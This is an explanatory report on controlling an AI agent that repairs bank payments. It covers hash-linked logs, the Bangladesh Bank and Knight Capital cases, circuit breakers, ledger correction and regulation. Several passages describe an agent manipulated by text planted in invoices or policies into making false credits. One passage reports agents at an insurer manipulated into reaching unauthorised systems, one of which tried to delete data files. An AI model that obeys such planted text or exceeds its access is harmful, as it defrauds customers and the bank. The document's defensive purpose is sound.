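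| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credit Weber €500 | 0000 | 7f3a |
| 2 | Credit the accomplice €9,000 | 7f3a | c21e |
| 3 | Credit another customer €120 | c21e | 88b0 |

If someone changes €9,000 to €900 in the second entry, that entry's hash is no longer c21e, but the third entry still contains c21e. To hide the change, they must recalculate the third entry and every later one. An intruder who controls the whole log can do this in seconds, so the bank should send the latest hash to a separate system every few minutes. Changing an entry made before the last copy will then leave a mismatch, though the intruder can still rewrite newer entries without leaving one.

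The log is tamper-evident, which means it reveals changes but doesn't prevent them. To restore the original text, the bank needs a copy of the log elsewhere. Numbering the entries helps to reveal missing ones, provided the ledger software assigns the numbers and the agent can't skip the log.

Even a perfect log, such as the one SAFR requires, proves only that the agent made an entry. In the example, the accomplice was never owed €9,000, but the second line still passes every hash check because the hashes are calculated from whatever the agent submitted.

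| Scenario | Item matching | Suspense checks | Change alerts | Linked log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt's €8,400 sent to the attacker | No, the outgoing message is wrong too | No | Yes, if the agent changed the payee record | No |
| €285,000 split among thirty accounts | Yes | No, the account clears exactly | Only if they cover the agent's procedures | No |
| €9,000 credit with no payment behind it | Yes | Yes | No | No |
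| Altered interest rate | No | No | Yes | No |
| Poisoned loan policy | No | No | Only if they cover the agent's documents | No |
| Old transactions overwritten in the database | Only if the bank matches old items again | No | No | Yes |

The log alone is enough to detect only one of these six scenarios. In the other five, investigators can still use it to find everything else the agent did after the first false entry.

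### When thieves also falsify the confirmations

In February 2016, thieves stole about $81 million from the dollar account that Bangladesh's central bank held at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Without using an AI agent, they broke into the central bank's computers, sent payment instructions that looked genuine, and interfered with the records that staff would have used to notice the theft.

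The US Department of Justice set out the technical evidence in a 2018 criminal complaint, which is an FBI agent's sworn statement of allegations, not a court's findings. On 29 January, the intruders moved through Bangladesh Bank's network to the system that connected the bank to Swift, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. They then used that system to send the New York Fed authenticated orders to pay accounts in the Philippines and Sri Lanka. In its lawsuit against a Philippine bank and others, Bangladesh Bank (2019) says the orders went out on 4 February, after business hours and just before the Friday and Saturday weekend in Bangladesh.

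| | Amount |
|---|---|
| The thieves tried to take | Nearly $1 billion |
| Left the account in New York | About $101 million |
| Stopped by the receiving bank in Sri Lanka | $20 million |
| Lost through the Philippines | $81,001,662.12 |

The bank normally kept a database record of each Swift message and printed a paper copy. According to the Justice Department's complaint, the thieves' malware deleted the fraudulent messages from the database and interfered with the document confirmations. Researchers quoted by Fortune (2016) said it could also intercept incoming confirmations and change the account balances in the logs.

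On the morning of 5 February, an official found the printer tray empty and couldn't print the messages manually either. He said in his police complaint, reported by Insurance Journal, "We thought it was a common problem just like any other day." SecurityWeek reports that the bank took nearly four days to halt the payments and blamed printer and software problems for the delay.

Staff shut down the Swift server that day, which happened to preserve the malware that deleted the messages. The thieves had set it to erase itself at 6 a.m. on the 6th, but it could not run while the server was off, so investigators were able to examine it.

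In late 2015, the same group attacked a Vietnamese bank that used PDF files instead of paper. According to the Justice Department, the malware altered the files just before staff read them. Swift describes two attacks with this pattern as having four steps, in which the thieves broke in, obtained valid logins, sent the messages and finally hid the evidence.

Bangladesh Bank received outside confirmations, but through the same computers that had sent the orders. A bank with a payment agent should have a different team download the central bank's statement on a computer that neither the agent nor its login can reach. It should also treat a missing report as an alarm. If the overnight confirmations haven't arrived by 8 a.m., the bank can hold outgoing payments until somebody gets the statement another way.

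A linked log with copies elsewhere would have exposed the deleted messages. But it would have recorded the fraudulent orders as authentic, because the thieves used the bank's own system to send them.

### Rebuilding a decision from one case number

Once a bank finds a suspicious entry, investigators need to know why the agent made it. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a system built for this purpose at an unnamed US institution. Its agents check the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. US law requires lenders to give rejected applicants the actual reasons, so the institution must be able to reconstruct each decision.

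The paper sets out five rules that the system should satisfy in every case:

1. Every action carries the same case number.
2. An agent uses only the tools allowed for its role and task.
3. Every decision that depends on a policy uses the current, approved version.
4. The model receives selected fields with personal details removed, never the original documents.
5. An auditor can reconstruct the whole basis of the decision from the case number alone.

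Before the system saves a decision, a program checks the records for that case. It collects every event with the case number and looks for gaps in their sequence. It then checks that the events include the policy version, proof that personal details were removed before the model received the data, the tools the agent used and the final decision. It also tests the events against the rules. If anything is missing or breaks a rule, the case goes to a person.

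Guda and colleagues prove that the check passes a case exactly when all five rules hold. The proof assumes that every tool request goes through the controls, that the permissions and policy labels are correct, and that nobody can secretly alter the log. These are large assumptions, and the log in particular needs the protections described above. They also acknowledge that a case with complete records can still contain a wrong decision.

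The same limit applies to manipulation. An auditor who compares the recorded reasons with the policy can find an attack that made the agent depart from the policy. In Brandt's case, though, a policy might allow the agent to take a missing account number from an invoice. The agent would then have followed the policy and left complete records, so the comparison would not reveal the attack.

A bank would also have to run the check earlier for a payment agent. The identification agents mostly use tools to look things up, so they have changed little by the time the check runs. The repair agent's tool call posts the entry, so a check after that call would send the case to a person only after the money had moved.

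Guda and colleagues report that about four in five applications got a decision the same day, compared with a median of two to three days before. The rest went to staff and took up to a week. The paper's three negative results are more useful.

In the first failure, the compliance team removed an extra identity check for applicants with high credit scores. Nobody had yet approved the new policy for the agent's use, so the agent kept applying the old one and running checks that were no longer required. Internal auditors found the problem, which the system's own monitoring had missed. The check on case records could have passed these cases, because the old policy was still the newest approved version. Guda and colleagues suggest sending cases to staff whenever a newer version is waiting for approval. They inconsistently describe the approval step as both the cause of the delay and a remedy introduced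 after the failure.

The second negative result was that the tools logged their actions without case numbers, so auditors couldn't tell which records belonged to which applicant. The institution had to change and retest every tool. A bank trying to reverse false entries could see from such a log that something had gone wrong, but not which customers it affected.

The third was that roughly one in nine applicants couldn't use the automated process, because it required both a working phone number and email address. This problem has little to do with false entries, but a security test wouldn't have revealed it.

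All this evidence is self-reported. The audit records are confidential, so outsiders cannot check the results. The authors have published software that implements the rules, but it runs on invented data and produced none of the reported results.

### What should stop the agent

A circuit breaker halts the agent automatically when a set condition is met. One occurrence should be enough for clear errors, such as a credit with no payment message behind it or a missing number in the log. Other conditions, such as forty payments to new accounts in an hour, might indicate an attack or normal month-end activity, so the bank has to set their thresholds from past data.

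The agent should also stop when the bank can't check it. EFR proposes a separate "guard agent" to review high-impact actions, and says that if the guard is unavailable, the system must pause, refer the action to a person or fall back to a restricted mode. This rule is sensible for any control, including the log and the posting service, because otherwise an attacker could disable the control before manipulating the agent. A language model shouldn't be the only guard, since it may share the agent's weaknesses.

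False alarms delay payments and create manual work. Suppose the breaker tests the agent's behaviour every ten minutes, or 144 times a day, and each false alarm stops the agent for two hours. At 167 payments an hour, each stop would delay about 333 payments, which staff would need almost 17 hours to repair by hand.

| False alarms per test | False stops | Staff hours a day, on average |
|---|---|---|
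| 1% | 1.4 a day | 24 |
| 0.1% | About one a week | 2.4 |

An attacker might also trigger stops to disrupt the bank. The bank can reduce the damage by stopping only part of the agent's work. If the alarm concerns payments to new accounts, for example, the agent could continue with internal corrections. But if the alarm suggests that someone has changed the agent's procedures, the bank should stop all of its work, because a false rule could affect any item.

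### Half-finished payments and restarting

When the breaker trips, some payments will be in progress. The ledger may have debited Brandt's account for €8,400 while the message to the other bank hasn't been sent. If everything stops there, Brandt has lost the money and Keller hasn't received it.

EFR recommends "two-phase commit" for irreversible actions. In the first phase, each system prepares its part of the action and confirms that it can complete it. In the second, a coordinating program tells all the systems to finish or all to cancel. If the breaker trips before the second phase, they all cancel. This works between the bank's own systems, but another bank or a payment network usually won't take part. If a message may already have left the bank, the bank has to check with the network whether it arrived.

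EFR also recommends idempotency keys, which are unique numbers that prevent the same request from taking effect twice. If it's unclear whether Brandt's payment went through, the software can send the request again with the same number. A system that has already processed a payment with that number returns the earlier result instead of paying again. The paper lists these measures briefly and reports no tests of them, and according to its disclaimer, firms shouldn't rely on it as formal guidance for regulatory compliance.

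Any employee who works with the agent should be able to stop it, but restarting it should take two people. The operations manager shouldn't be able to restart it alone, because after eight hours more than 1,300 items are waiting and the manager has a strong reason to assume that the alarm was false. A second person, from the security team, can confirm that somebody has found the cause, removed the false text and checked the entries made since the last clean reconciliation. The agent must not have permission to restart itself or to change the conditions that stop it.

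### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US stock broker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because it couldn't quickly stop a faulty program. The program was ordinary software, and nobody had attacked it. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US market regulator, the SEC, describes what happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings.

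A technician had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market. The eighth still had old code, which no longer counted how much of an order it had already filled. When 212 customer orders reached that server, it kept sending orders for them even after they had been filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of others.

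Between 8:01 a.m. and the market opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails about the error. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Many of the unwanted trades went into an account for positions that Knight's systems couldn't match to a customer's order, much like a bank's suspense account. The account had a $2 million limit, but no program enforced it. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of almost $150 million a minute, so an automatic stop at $2 million would have acted in about a second. Senior staff noticed the account growing when the market opened, but their monitoring screen didn't show the limits, issued no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy.

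Knight also had no procedure for halting the program, so its technicians looked for the fault while orders were still going out. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that worked. The old code on those servers then started sending unwanted orders too.

The Knight case is better evidence for stopping first and investigating afterwards than for estimating how much each minute of delay would cost a bank. Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $10 million a minute, by trading shares at changing prices. A payment agent with a €50,000 daily limit can't lose money that fast. Bank staff who try to correct the repair agent's instructions while it is still posting could make the same mistake as Knight's technicians.

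### Correcting 240 false entries among 48,000

Suppose a bank discovers that its repair agent has followed a false rule for 12 days. The agent made 48,000 entries in that time, and 240 of them, or 0.5%, were false. The bank has stopped the agent and must correct the ledger without losing the 47,760 valid entries.

The bank first has to find the false entries. Suppose a program compares all 48,000 entries with the original payment messages and 960 don't match. These include the 240 false entries and 720 legitimate ones, such as those for customers who have changed their names. If staff spend fifteen minutes on each mismatch, the review takes 240 hours, or about 34 working days for one person. The comparison may also miss some false entries. If it finds only 95% of them, 12 will stay in the ledger.

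The bank could instead restore a backup from before the attack. This would remove every false entry, including any that nobody has found, but it would also remove the agent's 47,760 valid entries and everything other staff and programs posted in those 12 days, such as wages and card payments. Re-entering just the agent's valid entries by hand would take almost 2,400 hours at three minutes each.

With reversing entries, the bank leaves all 48,000 entries in place and adds 240 new ones. To reverse the accomplice's €9,000, it debits his account and credits the suspense account. An auditor can then see both the false entry and its correction. A program separate from the agent should post the reversals after two people approve the list, since a mistake in the list would create new false entries. Each reversal should carry the number of the original entry so that nobody can reverse the same entry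 twice.

The third method, replay, starts with a clean backup in a separate copy of the ledger. Software then repeats every entry in the log except the 240 false ones, in the original order, and calculates interest and fees from the corrected balances. The log has to include entries from every source, because a log of only the agent's entries would leave out the wages and card payments.

The methods give different results if the accomplice has already spent the money. Suppose he had €1,000 before the false credit and then sent €9,500 to another bank.

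| | Balance in the accomplice's account |
|---|---|
| Before the attack | €1,000 |
| After the false credit of €9,000 | €10,000 |
| After he sends €9,500 to another bank | €500 |
| If the bank restores the old backup | €1,000, although €9,500 has gone |
| If the bank posts a reversing entry | −€8,500 |
| If the bank replays the log without the false credit | −€8,500 |

When the software replays the accomplice's payment of €9,500, his account holds only €1,000 because the false credit has been left out. Normal rules would reject the payment, but the software has to accept it to reach the right balance, because the money really left. The software must also be disconnected from the payment network, or it would send 12 days of payments a second time.

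Reversing entries are the best choice for 240 false entries in an otherwise sound ledger, though the bank still has to correct the fees, interest and credit ratings that resulted from the false balances. Replay is better when the attacker changed an interest rule or overwrote part of the database, because too many later figures depend on the altered rule or data. The bank can also use replay to check the reversals, since any difference between the balances in the replayed copy and the corrected ledger means that something was missed.

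Neither method can find a false entry that looks valid in every record. If the bank missed 12 of the 240 false entries, replay would repeat them.

### Money that has settled elsewhere

Suppose the 240 false entries average €5,000, or €1.2 million in total, and the recipients have already sent a quarter of the money to other banks. The bank can correct all 240 with reversing entries, but this leaves €300,000 in overdrafts that it must try to collect. If an attacker opened the accounts under false names, the bank will probably collect very little.

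Even Citibank had to go to court over part of its mistaken payment to Revlon's lenders, although some recipients voluntarily returned about $385 million, according to Choate's *Federal Appeals Court Rules Citibank Entitled to Recover $500M Erroneous Payment*. The recipients who refused were investment firms with known addresses and assets, so they were much easier to pursue than thieves.

Bangladesh Bank has had a harder time recovering its money. The thieves moved the $81 million through several accounts, a money transfer business and casino gambling operators, and most of it was still missing by 2018. *RCBC mulls over appeal of NY decision on Bangladesh cyberheist* (2024) reports that a New York appeals court dismissed three of Bangladesh Bank's claims in February 2024 but allowed the case to continue. *Court orders seizure of $81mn from Philippines' RCBC* (2025) reports that a court in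 Dhaka ordered the seizure of $81 million from RCBC, the Philippine bank, in September 2025, but an order in one country doesn't transfer money held in another. The New York Supreme Court was still issuing decisions in *Bangladesh Bank v. Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation* in 2026, ten years after the theft.

By contrast, the receiving bank noticed irregularities in the $20 million sent to Sri Lanka and stopped it before it reached the intended recipient. A bank that discovers a false payment should therefore call the receiving bank before correcting its own ledger, because an hour's delay could lose the money but would not make the reversing entry any less effective.

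## Showing auditors and supervisors that the controls work

No binding rule in Singapore, the UK, the US or the EU appears to deal specifically with AI agents posting to a ledger yet. Most guidance that mentions agents is voluntary, and most of the laws that bind banks were written before these agents existed. A bank can still fail an audit because of its repair agent, since the older laws require accurate books and control over who changes them, with no exception for entries chosen by a language model.

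The bank has to convince auditors, who check its accounts and the controls behind them, and supervisors, the public authorities that oversee it and can order it to make changes. Neither group will have watched the agent work, so the bank needs records they can check for themselves.

### The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices

The Financial Stability Board published the final version of its 12 practices on 15 October 2026. Four concern the whole firm: strategy, accountability, risk management and the ability to adapt. The other eight concern each use of AI: risk assessment, choice of technology, data, explainability, performance, human oversight, cyber security and suppliers. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists all 12, none of which is specific to ledgers.

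The FSB's AI practices aren't binding. Its June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), described them as a "menu" rather than an international standard, but "strongly encouraged" boards to refer to them. They will probably influence supervisors anyway, according to a law-firm note, Mondaq's *The FSB’s Sound Practices For Responsible AI Adoption*, because they bring together what major regulators already want.

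Firms may apply the practices in proportion to their size and the importance of the task. A bank can scale them down only a little for the repair agent, because payments are a critical function at almost any bank.

The final report is stricter about agents than the draft. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the final version calls more intensive human oversight "critical" in higher-risk uses and that it tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. The rule that a person must confirm every new account number is one such trigger.

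In its final report, the Board also dropped its advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees" and warned instead that they don't reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The change seems right for the repair agent. A clerk who pays the wrong person can explain the decision and be held accountable for it, but the agent's explanation is poor evidence, and only people can be accountable for what it did.

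One case study in the final report closely resembles the sabotage scenarios. DIGIT reports that in tests at a large life insurer, agents could be manipulated into trying to reach unauthorised systems, and one tried to delete data files. DIGIT doesn't give the number of attempts or describe any successful deletion, so the success rate is unknown. But the case shows that the danger extends beyond coding agents at small companies.

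### Where firms resisted

JPMorgan Chase told the Board that it was working on eight practices for governing agents. They include least privilege, records that distinguish an agent's actions from a person's, limits on when an agent may act alone, circuit breakers, and a named human who is accountable. A bank that applied all eight to the repair agent would have most of the controls it needs.

But JPMorgan asked the Board not to require the same controls for every agent. It wants each firm to choose controls based on its own assessment of the agent's risk, and it prefers guidance with examples to fixed technical requirements. This is partly reasonable, because an agent that summarises meetings doesn't need a suspense-account check. The weakness is that the risk assessment can be wrong. A bank could rate the repair agent as low-risk because its corrections stay inside the bank, and then skip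 the controls that would stop the €9,000 credit to the accomplice. An auditor should therefore examine the rating before the controls.

JPMorgan did ask for minimum controls for one group, the companies that supply agents to banks. The Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body for large financial firms, wrote in its own response that most large language models in finance come from a few suppliers that don't share their training data, testing methods or validation data, and that a bank may lack the bargaining power to demand more (GFMA, 2026). This makes it hard for a bank to judge the model, but the bank itself controls the permissions, the posting service and the log, so it remains responsible for any gaps in them.

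GFMA objected to several passages that it thought supervisors might turn into requirements:

- It wanted dedicated tools for keeping an inventory of AI systems, detailed documentation and named cyber-security frameworks to appear only as examples.
- It opposed any suggestion that every use of AI needs human oversight, and said automated checks could be enough for low-risk work.
- It warned against putting complex, untested methods for recovering from an extreme AI-enabled attack ahead of proven measures such as access control and monitoring.

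The last objection is the least convincing for a ledger, because restoring a copy and reconciling it with outside records is ordinary banking practice, even if some recovery methods may well be immature. The Association also demanded that human oversight count only if it works in practice, and said that a formal review step isn't enough. This would make audits harder to pass. The three approvals of Citibank's Revlon payment would have failed this test.

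The two responses shouldn't count as independent opinions. They use nearly identical wording to object to "synthetic employees" and to describe agent governance as "nascent", and JPMorgan says it supports many of the trade associations' comments. The firms got what they wanted on "synthetic employees". The Board strengthened its advice on human approval but aimed the stronger wording at higher-risk uses, which leaves firms much of the flexibility they asked for.

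### Singapore and the United Kingdom

Singapore's financial regulator, MAS, proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. They cover board oversight, risk management and controls from development to retirement. The guidelines will apply to agents, but they still weren't final in August 2026. Fintech News Singapore reported that MAS had not committed to making SAFR mandatory.

A bank that departs from MAS guidelines commits no offence, but MAS can take the bank's compliance into account when it assesses how risky the bank is. So a bank in Singapore should probably collect evidence as if the guidelines were binding.

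In the UK, the Bank of England is still studying agents in payments at the request of its Financial Policy Committee. It also plans rules on cyber and technology risk, but banks can't prepare evidence for them until the wording is settled. Existing operational-resilience rules require banks to identify important services such as payments, set a limit on how long each could be disrupted, and show that they can stay within that limit in severe but plausible scenarios. A repair agent that has followed a false rule for 12 days would make a good scenario.

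The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how UK firms treat customers and markets, published *AI in financial services* (2026) on 19 October, with examples of good and poor practice. It added no rules and expects firms to apply the existing ones to AI. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, the regulator found that some firms had introduced AI before deciding who was responsible for it, so staff had no clear way to raise problems. Others had no formal process for testing and approving AI, which left gaps in their records.

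The regulator also wants firms to include significant AI failures and near-misses in their incident reporting, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). When an employee rings Keller and stops Brandt's €8,400, the bank has lost nothing but has had a near-miss. It should at least record the case and check whether the same false account number appears in other payments. The regulator plans a framework on agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability, which could eventually settle questions about ledger agents that current rules leave open.

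### The United States

Model-risk guidance describes how banks should test and monitor their models, such as those that estimate whether a borrower will repay. The Federal Reserve's revised guidance, supervisory letter SR 26-2 of April 2026, does not cover generative or agentic AI.

Because SR 26-2 excludes the repair agent, an examiner can't fault the agent for departing from it, and the bank can't use compliance with it as evidence that the agent is safe. A conventional statistical model that works alongside the agent, such as one that scores payments for fraud, could still be within scope.

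A bank's general control duties are the same whether a clerk or an AI agent makes a ledger entry. US safety-and-soundness standards require banks to have internal controls suited to their size and risks. For companies listed in the US, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also requires management to assess its internal control over financial reporting every year. At larger companies, the outside auditor gives a separate opinion on those controls. The controls should provide reasonable assurance that the records are accurate, that money leaves only with management's authorisation, and that the company would prevent or promptly detect any unauthorised use of assets large enough to matter in its accounts.

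Auditors judge a weak control by the error it could let through, as well as by errors that have already happened. The weakness can therefore matter even if the only known error is a single false credit of €9,000, which wouldn't noticeably change a large bank's accounts. If there is a reasonable possibility that a material error wouldn't be caught in time, the bank has a "material weakness", and management can't describe its controls as effective. The original repair agent could post up to €40 million a day without approval. Whether this is a material weakness depends on the bank's size and its other checks, such as the nightly matching of items with payment messages.

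FINRA, which oversees US brokers, warns in its 2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report that AI agents may act without human approval, exceed their authority or take so many steps that nobody can trace the result. It suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access, where to involve people, how to record the agent's actions and how to restrict it. The report creates no new duties, and FINRA has no authority over a bank's deposit ledger, but the report gives a bank's brokerage arm a fair idea of what an examiner will ask.

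### The European Union

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to EU banks and most other financial firms since 17 January 2025. It regulates their information technology and has no separate rules for AI agents, but it covers the repair agent because the agent is part of the software that runs the bank's payments.

DORA gives auditors fairly definite requirements to check. Banks must limit access to what approved tasks need, control changes to their systems, and test their continuity plans at least once a year. When they restore backup data using their own systems, those systems must be physically and logically separate from the source. They must then check the recovered data, including by reconciling it. The bank's management body is ultimately responsible for all this. If an outside company supplies the model, the bank will usually also have to meet DORA's requirements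 for contracts with technology suppliers.

Banks must report major incidents to their supervisor, so the file on the 240 false entries would need to show when staff first knew about the entries and how they classified the incident. Classification could be awkward because part of DORA's test concerns malicious unauthorised access to systems, and someone who plants text in an invoice never logs in to them. The bank would do better to classify the incident by its effects on customers and data than to argue about whether planting the text counts as unauthorised access.

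The EU's AI Act has a more specific rule on human oversight, but only for "high-risk" systems. People who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias. Under an amendment that came into force in July 2026, the duties for the high-risk uses listed in the Act do not apply until 2 December 2027.

Payment repair isn't among those uses. The main one in banking is assessing individuals' creditworthiness. If the bank later lets the repair agent's results decide whether a person gets a loan, it will have to review the classification.

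| Text | Does it bind a bank because of its repair agent? | Most relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Stability Board practices | No | Triggers for human approval |
| MAS guidelines | Not as law, and not final in August 2026 | Board oversight and controls on each use of AI |
| UK operational-resilience rules | Yes | Recovery within the bank's own time limit |
| SR 26-2 | No, agents are outside its scope | None for the agent itself |
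| US internal-control duties | Yes, for listed companies | Access, approvals and reconciliation |
| FINRA's 2026 report | No, and it addresses brokers | Records of what the agent did |
| DORA | Yes | Access limits and a yearly recovery test |
| AI Act's human-oversight rule | No, unless the use becomes high-risk | A record of why the use isn't high-risk |

### The evidence file

A bank can prepare one file for auditors and supervisors. For an auditor to decide within a week whether the repair agent's controls worked throughout the past year, the file needs a permission list, test results, approval records, the report of a stop-and-restore drill and the name of an owner.

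The team that runs the agent has a reason to make it look good, so someone outside the team should assemble the file from the original logs. The auditor should be able to pick any payment and follow its case number from the incoming message to the ledger entry. If a few randomly chosen payments can't be traced this way, there is little point in reading the rest of the file.

### The permission list

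The list of permissions should come directly from the settings of the ledger and the posting service. The bank adds the business reason for each permission, every change during the year and who approved it. It also includes the results of direct requests testers sent under the agent's login, because these show what the systems actually refuse.

An auditor should reject a list of permissions copied from the agent's instructions or from a design document, since neither controls what the login can do. A list that covers only 31 December isn't enough either, because the agent might have had permission to change phone numbers only from March to May. The list must also include the posting service's own login, because that login can post almost anything. One ledger entry that the listed permissions don't explain is a good reason to doubt the whole list.

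### Test results

The file should list the exact versions of the model, instructions, tools and posting service that the bank tested. It should also include the number of independent attack campaigns and their budgets, the legitimate tasks the agent completed, and the state of the database afterwards.

Auditors are most likely to reject test results for being out of date. If the bank tested the agent in March and the supplier replaced the model in June, the results cover less than half the year. The Financial Stability Board warns in its final report, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), that agents' capabilities can change "if they gain access to new tools or receive new prompts". An auditor should also reject a supplier's safety report as a substitute for testing the bank's agent, because the supplier tested the model without the bank's tools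 or permissions.

The posting service is easier to audit than the agent because its rules are fixed. One test of each kind of case can be enough, provided the bank can prove that nobody changed the code afterwards.

### Approval records

Each record should show who approved the item and when, what was on the screen, and which independent source the person checked. For Brandt's payment, the source would be the phone call to Keller, and the record would include the number the employee dialled and the account number Keller gave.

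The auditor should reject the approvals if the log shows that one employee approved all 200 of a day's referred items in 50 minutes, even though every field is complete. That is 15 seconds per item instead of three minutes. JPMorgan Chase recommends looking at patterns of approvals, changes and overrides to find reviewers who are rubber-stamping. The auditor should also reject approvals made through shared logins or dated after the payment left.

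A random sample can miss many faulty approvals. At 200 a day over 250 working days, the bank makes 50,000 approvals a year. If an auditor checks 60 at random and finds nothing wrong, then at 95% confidence up to 4.9% of the year's approvals, or about 2,400, could still be faulty. A year without a refusal may mean that every payment was good or that nobody was checking. Planting false payments in the queue and seeing whether they are refused helps to tell which.

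### A stop-and-restore drill

Testers plant 20 false corrections among a day's 4,000 items in a copy of the ledger and trigger the circuit breaker. They record when the alarm went off and when the agent made its last entry. If the agent took six minutes to stop, it could have completed about 17 more items. Another team, which doesn't know which corrections are false, then has to find and reverse them. The testers compare the result with a clean copy and check that the agent can't restart until two people approve.

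The auditor should reject a drill that took place only on paper, or one in which the recovery team had the list of false entries. Opening a backup proves little if nobody reconciled the balances. The report should also include failures. If the team found 19 of the 20 false entries, the auditor needs to know why it missed the last one and whether the bank has fixed the cause.

The drill has to cover the time when the agent is unavailable. Repairing a full day's items by hand takes about 29 people, so a bank that has kept only two reviewers can't truthfully write "staff will take over" in its plan. It needs extra trained staff or an order of priority, such as wages before transfers between a customer's own accounts. JPMorgan Chase also recommends considering what happens when a model supplier's service fails or changes, and the same drill can test this.

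### A named owner

The owner answers for the agent, its approved use and its controls. The file should contain the owner's signed acceptance, the date it took effect, and the name of a deputy for nights and holidays. It should also show the owner's decisions, for example by recording who approved the last change to the permissions and why.

An auditor should reject a committee, a supplier or a former employee as the agent's named owner. The auditor should also reject an owner who can't stop the agent or wasn't told when the model changed. The owner shouldn't have sole authority to approve exceptions to the agent's limits, for the same reason that the operations manager can't restart the agent alone. In a short interview, the auditor can ask the owner what the agent may write, when it last failed and how to stop it, then check the answers against the rest of the file.
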